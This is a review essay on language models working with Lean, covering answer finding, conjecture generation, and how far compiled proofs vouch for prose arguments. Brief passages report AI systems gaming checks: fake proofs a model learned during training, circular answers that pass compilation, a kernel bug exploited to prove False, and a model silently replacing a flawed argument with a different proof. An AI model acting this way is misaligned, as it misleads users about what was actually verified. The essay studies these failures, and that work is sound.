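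Sivakumar and colleagues' main result is that, with the answer withheld, LEAN-FIRE let GPT-4.1 correctly formalise 13 PutnamBench problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 seven, which they believe were the first successes of that kind. These successes do not show that LEAN-FIRE was needed. Over all 457 problems and ten attempts, the plain prompt produced more unseen statements equivalent to the reference than LEAN-FIRE did, about 20 against 14 with GPT-4.1 and about 25 against 19 with DeepSeek-V3.1. The plain prompt's PutnamBench successes are not reported separately.

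It is also unclear which problems the team tested. They exclude the five example problems from the evaluation, but one near miss they show is a generated statement for the determinant problem, which is one of the five. That statement has the right formula in the answer but a misplaced factorial in the theorem. Five problems could change a score by only about one point, which is enough to matter for the BEq+ results but not for the large gains on ConJudge.

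### Whether models conjecture better inside a formalisation

When the models had to write only the answer, they did far worse. GPT-4.1 matched the reference under `equiv_rfl` on 15 of 457 problems with one attempt and 23 with ten. DeepSeek-V3.1 matched it on 17 and 26. Sivakumar and colleagues compare these figures with the ConJudge scores and conclude that models conjecture better while writing a full formalisation, probably because they have seen the answers in that setting before. They found signs of this in the outputs, such as a helper function, `IsMagicSquare`, that otherwise appears only in the benchmark's reference.

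The two scores come from different checks. ConJudge accepts any equivalent expression of the answer and does not require the code to compile, while `equiv_rfl` rejects {4, 0} for {0, 4}. Comparing the scores therefore may not show that writing Lean helps the model to find the answer, which would be a point in favour of interleaving.

Neither model matched the answer to any of the 114 true-or-false problems in one attempt, although a model that always replied `True` would surely have matched many of them, since they began as theorems to prove. The task's prompt asks for the expression, proposition or value that represents the solution, so a model could reasonably reply with the claim itself, which `rfl` would not equate with `True`. ConJudge's instructions, however, allow a theorem that simply asserts a claim to count as containing the conjecture that the claim is true. On up to a quarter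 of the benchmark, a model can therefore get credit for translating the question inside a formalisation but none for giving the same content alone.

*Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* tests more fairly whether models can find answers by themselves. It also compares answers in Lean, but uses several tactics and a trained prover to establish that two answers are equal. Given each problem's Lean statement with the answer missing, the open model Qwen3-32B found 201 of 346 PutnamBench answers (58%), and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 found 290 (84%). The ConjectureBench experiment used two different models, but these results are so far above 3% that the strict check probably explains most of the low scores there.

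### Later tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun LEAN-FIRE on a newer model. Two later systems address a similar question, and both separate finding the answer from proving it.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, call problems with the answer withheld Hard Mode. In their system, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solves the problem in prose, then checks and corrects its solution for up to 30 rounds. It then writes the answer into the Lean statement, and a separate prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, tries to prove the completed statement. The first prose solution had the right answer for 265 of 340 PutnamBench problems, and checking and correcting raised this to 293.

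They also tried two ways of mixing the work. In one, a model had to find the answer and rewrite the Lean statement in a single step. In the other, the prover received the statement with both the answer and the proof missing. The counts are the number of theorems proved in 32 attempts.

| Method | PutnamBench (660) | miniF2F-Hard (244) | CombiBench (100) | FIMO-Hard (149) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in prose first, then rewrite | 36 | 201 | 9 | 3 |
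| Answer and rewrite in one step | 19 | 38 | 9 | 3 |
| Prover finds the answer itself | 23 | 57 | 9 | 3 |

Seventeen of the 36 PutnamBench successes were on problems with no answer to find, so the difference on the others was probably proportionally larger than 36 to 19. Asking a model for mathematics and exact Lean at once made it worse at the combination, the opposite of what the ConjectureBench comparison suggested. Liu and colleagues caution that the prover had no training on statements with a missing answer. In their method, only the answer passes from prose to Lean, so their result supports finding the answer first and then passing it to Lean, but does not test interleaving. They name a closer exchange between the two as future work.

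*Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* describes the second system, Enumerate-Conjecture-Prove, which does feed formal results back into the reasoning. GPT-5.4 first writes Python programs that search small cases. It then reasons from the output to a general answer and writes that in Lean. Lean checks that the answer compiles, and a separate check makes sure that it is a real answer. Goedel-Prover-V2 then tries to prove both the completed statement and its negation. If it proves the negation, the answer is wrong and GPT-5.4 starts again.

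One 2026 AIME problem concerns an isosceles triangle with whole-number sides and asks for the smallest possible length of one side. GPT-5.4 used Python to solve the key equation and search for the smallest valid case, and concluded that the answer is 245.

The developers tested 346 PutnamBench problems and 75 from 2026 competitions, held after the models' training data ended. The loop raised GPT-5.4's correct answers from 290 to 303 on PutnamBench and from 58 to 68 on the newer problems. Without the Python search, the totals fell back to 290 and 58. Without the return after a Lean disproof, they were 303 and 67. So the Python search over small cases accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the return after a disproof added one correct answer across the 421 problems. A disproof can help only if the prover finds it, and this prover was weak on these problems. With 32 attempts, the whole system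 proved its answer on only 17 of the PutnamBench problems and 18 of the newer ones.

That gap between 303 answers and 17 proofs also shows how much the usual PutnamBench scores depend on supplied answers. Logical Intelligence had proved 668 of the 672 problems by January 2026 with the answers given. In June 2026 the Lean leaderboard listed 33 results with the answers given and two with them withheld, the better of which was the 17 proofs.

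The check for a real answer is necessary because Lean accepts circular answers. For the AIME problem, a model can define the answer as the smallest number with the required property, then easily prove that it is the smallest such number. The developers therefore list the symbols each answer may use, such as plain numerals for the AIME, and reject anything else. GPT-5.4 working alone, with four attempts per problem, produced 142 PutnamBench solutions that compiled, but 134 of them failed this check.

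A small prover can sometimes find an answer while it looks for a proof. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained from a version of Kimina-Prover. They give it a Lean statement with a blank and eight possible answers. The model reasons at length, then writes one proof and a list of the answers the proof should cover. It may also propose new answers, but only integers or decimals, to rule out circular answers.

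In one experiment, Lin and colleagues left the correct answer out of every list. When the model had to choose from the list, Lean still accepted an answer for 6.6% of the statements. Those statements must be bad translations, since each problem has only one right answer. When the model could propose its own answer, the figure rose to 22.3%. That rise of nearly 16 points is evidence that a model trained to prove theorems can also find answers its solver missed. Lin and colleagues did not test the same prover without its written reasoning, so how much the reasoning contributed is still unknown.

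## Whether it helps a model propose new theorems

In every task discussed so far, the model was given a problem. Mathematicians also decide which statements are worth proving, and models have begun to propose new statements too. Informal reasoning could plausibly help with this, since a model might work through small cases in words, find a pattern, and assess whether it is interesting before writing a Lean statement.

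A proposed theorem has no reference answer to match, so researchers put it through some or all of these tests:

1. Lean compiles the statement.
2. The library does not already contain it. A proposal fails if the tactic `exact?` can prove it from a single existing fact.
3. Simple automation cannot prove it. The usual choice is `aesop`, a general-purpose search tactic.
4. A person or a program can prove it.
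5. It is interesting.

Lean can decide the first test and, once someone supplies a proof, the fourth. Its tactics can roughly check the second and third, but Lean cannot check the fifth. For positive x, the claim that x + 1/x is at least 1.37 would probably pass the first four tests, but nobody would want it. The claim that x + 1/x is at least 3 is false, but it would pass the first three because `exact?` and `aesop` reject a statement only by proving it. A theorem missing from Mathlib may also have been published decades ago.

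### Variations on a Mathlib file

*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura et al., 2025) builds a pipeline around the first three tests. A program copies the variable declarations and namespaces from a Mathlib file, because models that write this context themselves often import libraries that do not exist. OpenAI's o3 then reads the file and writes theorem statements without proofs. The prompt is to write as many "slight variations" on each theorem as possible. Statements that compile and are new become the file o3 reads in the next round, for up to 15 rounds.

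From 40 files, the pipeline produced 12,289 statements. Lean compiled 10,950 of them, 4,130 of those were new, and `aesop` failed to prove 3,776 of the new ones. These 3,776 count as non-trivial. They are about a third of the statements that compiled, and the novelty test removed nearly all the others. One of the files contains a single theorem, about commutators. o3 wrote 412 variations on it, and 108 counted as non-trivial. I doubt that many of those were worth stating.

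Nobody knows how many of the 3,776 conjectures are true. Onda and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 192 topology conjectures from one seed file, and the model proved 47 of them with 128 attempts at each. Further training on these and some related conjectures raised the share of successful attempts from 9% to 22%, but the number of conjectures proved rose only to 50. The other 142 may be false or just too hard for the model.

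The topology conjectures concern sets that are nearly open. The interior of a set is the largest open set inside it, and the closure is the smallest closed set that contains it. For the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, the interior drops the 0 and the closure adds the 1. Three definitions combine the two operations:

- A set is semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior.
- A set is pre-open if it lies inside the interior of its closure.
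- A set is alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior.

The interval above is semi-open but not alpha-open, because the final interior removes 0 again.

One theorem that the pipeline proposed and the prover proved is that the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open, which is easy but connects two of the notions. Another is that the interior of a semi-open set lies inside the interior of its closure. This is true of every set, and the printed Lean proof never uses the assumption that the set is semi-open.

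Onda and colleagues did not prompt o3 to explain why a variation might be true or worth stating. o3 reasons privately before it answers, but the pipeline does not keep that text, and they did not compare o3 with a model that answers immediately.

### Putting proved theorems back into the context

Much the same team later included proofs in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Conjecturing-Proving Loop. o3 is prompted to read a small Lean library and propose statements, which need not be true. Lean discards any that do not compile or are not new. o3 then makes up to 16 attempts to prove each remaining statement, reading Lean's error messages after each failure. Proved theorems are added to the library with their proofs, and the cycle repeats.

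The library began with only the three definitions above, renamed P1, P2 and P3 so that o3 could not recall facts about them. The team tested whether the loop would rediscover the published theorem that the intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. It did in 5 of 20 runs, each with a budget of 14 million tokens.

In the control, o3 wrote each statement and its proof together. It produced 328 theorems per run, compared with 106, but never the target. Chance alone would produce a gap of five runs to none about 2% of the time, by a one-sided test.

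Kasaura and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Let s be the chance that o3 states a given theorem and r the chance that one attempt at proving it succeeds. The control writes the statement and proof together, so it produces the theorem at a rate proportional to s × r. With up to N attempts at a fixed statement, the rate is instead proportional to s × (1 − (1 − r)ᴺ), which depends much less on r. Suppose o3 is equally likely to state an easy theorem, which it proves 90% of the time, and a hard one, which it proves 1% of the time. The control would find the easy theorem 90 times as often as the hard one. With up to 16 attempts per statement, the ratio falls to about 7. For the same total number of attempts, this method finds the hard theorem nearly twice as often as the control does.

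The control also put proved theorems back into the context, so it tests the separation of stating from proving but not the value of feedback. To test feedback, the team asked o3 to prove the target again. It succeeded in 7 of 80 attempts with the library from one of the five successful runs in its context, and in none of 80 with only the definitions. The contrast is clear, though the comparison favours these libraries because o3 had already succeeded with them once. The printed proof cites none of the earlier theorems, so o3 seems to have picked up ways of writing such proofs in Lean, not lemmas to cite.

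The team also asked each model 16 times to prove the target in English from the definitions alone. GPT-4o called the theorem false ten times and wrote six incorrect proofs. o3 called it false every time. Screening conjectures by informal reasoning is therefore risky, since o3 would probably have discarded this one. The result does not show that Lean is a better medium than prose, because o3 also failed in Lean when it had no library. Newer models may not make this mistake. Kasaura and colleagues kept o3 because GPT-5 was already too strong for the test.

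### Conjectures as exercises for a prover

A conjecture that doesn't interest mathematicians can still be useful if a prover learns from proving it. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) is motivated by a weakness of expert iteration, which learns only from successful proofs. At one point in its Isabelle experiments, a prover that could solve about 11% of its training problems made 2.5 million attempts at the others, and 131 were correct.

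Their Self-play Theorem Prover writes its own exercises, with one model in two roles. As conjecturer, the model reads a theorem, its proof and one lemma from that proof, then writes a related statement directly in Lean. As prover, it attempts these statements along with the unsolved ones from LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 Lean problems. A conjecture becomes training material for the conjecturer only if it meets three conditions:

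- At least one proof attempt succeeds, but no more than a quarter do.
- A successful proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer received.
- The shortest proof is not too short for the length of the statement. The program drops the lowest 20% by this ratio, which discourages statements that are hard only because they are complicated.

The first condition guarantees that the conjecture is true and hard for the current prover, so the conjectures get harder as the prover improves. Another step weights the selection towards the topics of the unsolved problems, because the conjecturer might otherwise produce conjectures on only one topic.

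In the Isabelle experiments, the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures, so it had far more successes to learn from. In Lean, the final system proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result, which came from a different model. This is good evidence that self-generated statements help a prover, but poor evidence that they have any other value, because "barely provable" describes a statement's difficulty for one model at one point in training. The conjecturer outputs only Lean statements, so the process involves no prose.

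*PhysProver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to PhysLean, a Lean library of physics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten conjectures for each of 2,933 existing lemmas. Of these, 6,971 (24%) compiled, compared with 89% of LeanConjecturer's variations on Mathlib. Three provers then found proofs for 2,608 of those. Reinforcement learning on the proved conjectures and the original lemmas raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score on 250 held-out lemmas from 34.0% to 36.4%, or six more problems. The gain is small, and because training used both conjectures and original lemmas, it does not show how much the conjectures contributed.

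Zhang and colleagues also tried the alternative most relevant here, writing conjectures in natural language first and then translating them into Lean with an autoformaliser. They report a low success rate, without giving figures, and went back to writing the conjectures directly in Lean. The autoformalisers had trouble finding the right header, the block of imports and definitions above a statement, because physics statements depend on so many earlier definitions. A model that writes Lean beneath an existing header avoids this problem. The natural-language approach therefore did worse because of the translation step, and nobody checked whether the ideas in its conjectures were better or worse than those written directly in Lean.

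### Ranking proposals in prose before formalising them

Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, use far more informal reasoning than any of these systems. They aim to find conjectures that would reorganise a field if proved. GPT Pro first looks for areas with suggestive partial results and drafts conjectures there in prose. Under a second prompt, it then acts as a critic and scores each draft out of ten for foundationality, novelty and potential significance, with reasons. A script turns each candidate into Lean only after this scoring, for the compile, `exact?` and `aesop` tests.

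All 20 candidates compiled, and neither tactic proved any of them. Wong and colleagues treat this as a sign of substance, but the Lean statements they print contain almost no mathematics. In the same style, the inequality x + 1/x ≥ 2 would look something like this:

```lean
∀ X : Object,
  InClass "least_value.object_class" X →
  HasProxy "least_value.proxy_object" X →
  LowerBoundRel "least_value.relation" X
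```

This statement does not contain x, 1/x or 2. It is a claim that any object with certain labels has a further label, and a tactic cannot derive one label from another. Any idea written in this form would pass the three tests. Two of the 20 candidates that passed were not conjectures but a draft list of research areas and a list of three directions.

The prose stage did distinguish between candidates, with the two lists scoring 2 on all three measures and the top candidate, about thresholds in random constraint problems, scoring 8.5. But GPT Pro graded its own proposals, no mathematician checked the grades, and even the two lists went on to the Lean stage. The 20 passes are therefore no evidence of whether ranking in prose finds better conjectures.

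Other systems from 2026 also do much of their work in prose. *Moonshine* (2026) started from the classical Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps and formulated a related conjecture about a class of neural networks, rather than trying to resolve the original. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), a reviewing agent scores each conjecture from 1 to 3 for interest, ambition and the need for new techniques, and can search the literature and run computations before scoring. *MECA* (2026) develops a conjecture together with possible ways to prove or refute it. Its evaluation measures whether the system can recover the conclusions of published articles without seeing them, which is a more demanding test than self-grading.

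### How far anyone can measure interest

According to *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), the mathematician Bryan Birch has proposed that a significant machine discovery should uncover a concrete structure and be important enough to start new research. Only later work can confirm that a discovery has started new research, so researchers need something they can measure sooner.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studies theorems that people single out, such as those Mathlib's documentation lists as a file's main results. The ratio of proof length to statement length ranks a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same area 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Dong and Ma's third condition uses essentially the same ratio, so their filter has some basis. A weighted combination of about 15 features reaches 78%, a language model reading only the statement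 reaches 76%, and the two together reach 81%.

Those figures are less useful for conjectures than they look, partly because many of the best features describe the proof, which an unproved conjecture does not have. The language model was also much weaker at choosing between close variants. Gangloff had another model write duller versions of 1,467 singled-out theorems, such as special cases and weaker statements. With the trivial versions left out, the judging model put the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing. The features did worse still once Gangloff removed those that gave away which theorem the file's text was leading up to. LeanConjecturer prompts for slight variations, so choosing among its conjectures is the kind of task these methods do worst.

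### Proposals with and without informal reasoning

| System | Informal reasoning behind a proposal | Compared with and without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play Theorem Prover | None | No |
| LeanConjecturer | Only o3's private reasoning | No |
| Conjecturing-Proving Loop | Only o3's private reasoning | No, only English proofs of one theorem |
| PhysProver | None requested in the final method | Yes, but without figures, and translation failed |
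| Wong and colleagues | Drafting and ranking, both in prose | No |

The system in *COMPOSE* (Busbib and Werman, 2026) predicts a theorem-like claim for a future paper from two sources, the network of papers that cite one another and the network of dependencies between formal theorems. It beat strong baselines at matching real papers from 2024 and 2025. But the model only reads prose as input, so the result does not show whether reasoning in words before proposing a theorem would help.

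Whether informal reasoning helps a model propose new theorems is untested. A useful experiment would give one model the same seed theorems, library and token budget under three conditions. In the first, it would write Lean statements immediately, so the experiment could not use models such as o3 that always reason before answering. In the second, it would work through examples in prose, say why a result might matter, and then write the statement. In the third, it would alternate between prose and Lean, with Lean returning errors, proofs and disproofs between passages of prose. The library has to be identical in each condition because, in the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, changing it raised the number of proofs of the target from zero to seven.

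Provers would then attempt every statement and its negation, so that false statements are not mistaken for hard ones. Mathematicians would rate the proved theorems, mixed with published theorems and dull variants of the published ones, without knowing which condition each came from. A second measure, which needs no raters, would be the number of theorems published after the model's training that it rediscovers, but this would not count good theorems that nobody else has found.

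## What a Lean check shows about the accompanying prose

Hybrid systems often produce Lean and prose together, and someone who reads only the prose may trust it because the Lean compiled. A compiled proof shows that the theorem is true, once someone has confirmed that the Lean statement is the intended one. The written argument may still be wrong, because the Lean may prove the same theorem in a different way.

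### Four questions about AI-written Lean

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives four questions to ask about a Lean project, particularly one that an AI wrote:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can answer most of the last three questions, though compiling can take effort. Buzzard's machine, for example, ran out of memory on Anthropic's Fermat proof. The third question covers tricks such as extra axioms or the fake proofs that Meituan's model learned to write during training.

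The fourth question became a practical one in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and free of `sorry`. The conjecture is that, starting from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd N with 3N + 1 eventually reaches 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel did not check certain parameters in one complicated kind of definition. A program that sent such a definition straight to the kernel could make it accept a proof of `False`, from which any theorem follows. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks those parameters.

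A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the file, because the proof exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda as well. The Lean team received a report of the kernel bug on 28 July and published a fix one hour later. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

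*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs a project through all of them. Claude wrote one of the four and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. A fake proof would now have to pass checks by several separately written programs, but these checks can't settle Buzzard's first question.

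### Lean code that states something else

Buzzard's example of a wrong statement is a definition equivalent to this one:

```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem becomes false in Lean if it is stated for all natural numbers a, b and c, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the definition, since a false statement can be well-formed.

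A Lean statement that mistranslates the prose is more dangerous when it is true, because its proof can compile, whereas no proof of a false statement will. A related problem appears in the mathematical results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, where some of the Lean code omits the main result. Buzzard counts 722 papers, about 45% of them (roughly 325) with some Lean code. He says that of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 (about 13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. The 13% is a share of the theorems with code, not of the 722 papers.

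Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra, had been open since 1960. OpenAI's paper gives a proof in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the Lean code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also proves less than the paper does. OpenAI had not claimed that the formalisations were complete. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises formalisations of "many" of the proofs, with more to follow, and Buzzard has the impression that some were unfinished on the release date.

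Other counts differ. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems, 42% with a complete Lean certificate, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs at about a third. The three counts may cover different things on different dates. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard found that nobody had yet run his tests systematically, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

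The first question is easier to answer when Mathlib already has more of the statement's vocabulary. OpenAI's results include a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so there is little room for error. By contrast, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

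Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is partial evidence that its formal statement is right. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That is reasonable for a theorem of this form, because if one group's definition were wrong, the real group would usually be missing from the classification's list of groups and the theorem would be false. But the proof would not reveal a definition that was too broad.

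### Lean code that proves it another way

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) separate two kinds of autoformalisation. In the first, the theorem is already stated in Lean, and a model uses a prose proof to produce a Lean proof. The model succeeds if the code compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms. In the second, the model faithfully translates a whole text, including every definition, statement and argument. Jana and colleagues required something close to the second kind, in that the Lean proof had to follow the original strategy.

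Two small examples show what the first kind allows. One theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a deliberately wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The first factor is also negative whenever x is below 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof. It returned a correct proof based on the correct multiplicities of the roots, which could look like this:

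```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have put the wrong factorisation into `h`, and `ring` would have failed. Lean did not catch the error because the model left it out of the Lean code.

In the other example, the prose proof correctly shows that tr(A²), the sum of the diagonal entries of A², is non-negative for a symmetric matrix A. It first changes coordinates so that A becomes diagonal. The model's Lean proof skips this step and uses the fact that the trace is the sum of the squares of A's entries, so compiling it does not check the prose proof.

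Bastounis and colleagues trace both results to how these systems work. The model revises its Lean code until the code proves the theorem, and nothing in that loop rewards keeping the original reasoning. If the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether smooth flows always stay smooth. OpenAI's answer is that a fluid that starts smooth and at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that writing and checking the Lean version took a further 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the code formalises "the results" in its papers on these equations and the related Euler equations, but "the results" could mean the main theorems or every lemma.

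Bastounis and colleagues compared two steps of the written Navier–Stokes proof with the closest Lean code. The first step is a lemma about undoing a derivative on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. OpenAI's paper takes a smooth function F and a function G whose derivative in a fixed direction is F. It bounds the first m derivatives of G using m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version uses m + 5, so its result is weaker.

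The difference comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers k, the frequencies that make up F. The terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and like 1/|k|⁴ in the Lean proof, and the faster rate requires one more derivative. In two dimensions the sum converges for any power above 2, so the power of 3 is enough and the extra derivative is unnecessary. The paper's stronger bound therefore looks correct, given the earlier estimate that the paper relies on.

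The second step is part of a proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a quantity using only the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also uses the gradient of that difference, the rate at which it changes from place to place. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses an easier case of the theorem together with another standard inequality, perhaps because the prover has to prove everything it uses.

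GPT-6 Astra took little more than three minutes to describe each mismatch, although the prompts specified where to look and what to suspect. Based on a preliminary look, Bastounis and colleagues also predict that OpenAI's Euler proof contains substantial mistranslations.

They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Neither mismatch is an error in the written proof. They conclude that it still needs the same peer review as any other, which follows from what they found.

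A correct formal proof rules out one serious possibility, that the prose argues for a false theorem, so the claim that it gives no information about the prose proof goes too far. A Lean proof of a slightly weaker lemma is also some evidence for the lemma in the prose, since it shows that a bound of the same kind holds. It is not evidence for the exact constant, the number of derivatives or the intermediate reasoning.

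### Whether faithful translation is harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematics faithfully is even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

One argument starts from an imagined textbook. Its author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a fixed set of variables and picks one, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ). The author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the sentence makes sense only if N exists. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, N does not exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve p = 0 for every n. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the sentence in that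 case.

To know when to refuse, the translator has to decide whether the equation has no solution for some n. Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more variables x, no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial on the list, even with a device that solves the halting problem. For any single n, the device could determine whether a program that searches for a solution ever finds one. But there are infinitely many values of n, and checking them one by one never ends if N does not exist. More elaborate definitions of N make the problem harder without limit, which is the basis for the paper's informal claim that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

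The translator can formalize the identity in Lean without addressing whether N exists. In Mathlib, `sInf` gives the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses `sInf` therefore sets N to 0 and r to 1 when N does not exist, and the identity compiles. The convention that keeps `sInf` defined everywhere hides a missing condition, as Mathlib's rule that 1/0 is 0 can.

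The theorem is a worst-case result about a single method that must give the right answer for every polynomial on an infinite list. It doesn't make any particular textbook hard to translate, just as the halting problem doesn't prevent people from proving that particular programs stop. Authors normally show that a smallest number exists before defining it. People can't decide the question for every polynomial either.

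The requirement that makes the problem hard is that the translator must always either translate faithfully or refuse. It could instead state the missing condition as a hypothesis:

```lean
theorem identity (B : ℕ → Prop) [DecidablePred B] (h : ∃ n, B n)
    (r : ℚ) (hr : r = 1 / (Nat.find h + 1)) :
    (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
  ring
```

Here `B n` stands for "the equation has no solution for this n". `Nat.find h` is the smallest such n, and Lean accepts the expression only if `h` is a proof that one exists. Anyone who applies the theorem to a particular polynomial has to supply that proof. Writing the assumption out changes the text slightly, but the reader can see the change. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the hardness argument itself.

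### How ordinary texts have fared

The failures in practice have had simpler causes. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who examined the results. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the proved parts of the algebraic geometry book seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib. The project had checked for faithfulness mostly with other AI models.

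Later projects have done better. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine they were satisfied with the formalisations Axiom announced in November, which include the Stacks Project, a very large textbook of algebraic geometry. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom also found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Formalising a written argument can therefore test it, provided someone records where the formal version differs.

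Authors can use Lean on their own work in the same way. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests that mathematicians who doubt one of their proofs formalise it to see whether the argument breaks. His example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in 2020 to validate a proof and a team led by Johan Commelin completed in 2022. People wrote that formalisation by hand, but a model working from the same prose might repair a broken step without telling the author, as GPT-6 Astra did with the cubic.

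Small projects can have the same trouble with statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how AI agents applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files of a website they had written. Six kernels accepted every file, but the agents still corrected thirteen statements on the site's pages that claimed more than the Lean proved, and listed twenty further discrepancies. In most of those twenty, the Lean proved something about its own definition, while the page discussed what the definition was meant to represent.

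### Ways to check the link

Bastounis and colleagues object that back-translation only moves the problem, because the new prose may misdescribe the Lean, and someone still has to compare that prose with the original argument. The objection is correct, but back-translation still helps readers who can't read Lean. However, prose can bring back an ambiguity that the Lean had resolved. A faithful back-translation of Buzzard's false statement might begin "for all natural numbers x, y and z", and a reader who takes the natural numbers to start at 1 would see nothing wrong.

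Reading the Lean statement avoids this and takes much less training than writing proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that after about ten hours of class he could confidently check that his research papers were formalised correctly, although he was probably the worst student in the class. He sometimes guides the definitions and statements and leaves the proofs to a model. Reading the statement works when a paper's concepts are already in Mathlib or in a library the reader trusts. It is much harder when the statement rests on thousands of lines of new definitions, and it doesn't check the written argument.

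To check the prose argument, someone has to compare it with the Lean step by step. *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, a set of ICML 2026 workshop slides by Mehta, Lu and colleagues, defines two scores for this comparison. Information preservation is the share of the prose steps that have a match in the Lean, and non-dilution is the share of the Lean steps that have a match in the prose. For example, if a student writes four steps, the Lean proof has ten, and three steps in each have a match in the other, information preservation is 0.75 and non-dilution is 0.3. To find matches, the system translates each Lean step into prose, and a language model judges whether the translation makes the same claim as the student's step.

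Mehta and colleagues scored 100 student proofs, ten for each of ten linear algebra problems. They counted the Lean steps in three ways.

| What counts as a Lean step | Information preservation | Non-dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Each lemma | 0.719 | 0.793 |
| Each `have` claim | 0.763 | 0.405 |
| Each proof state | 0.410 | 0.104 |

When lemmas were the unit, more than a quarter of the students' steps had no match. Using `have` claims instead matches a few of those steps but adds much more material that the students never wrote. Proof states have the lowest scores in both columns, despite the slides' conclusion that finer units capture more of the content. Low non-dilution is not necessarily a fault, because Lean needs details that people leave out. The scores also depend on the judge and do not measure whether the steps are connected in the same order.

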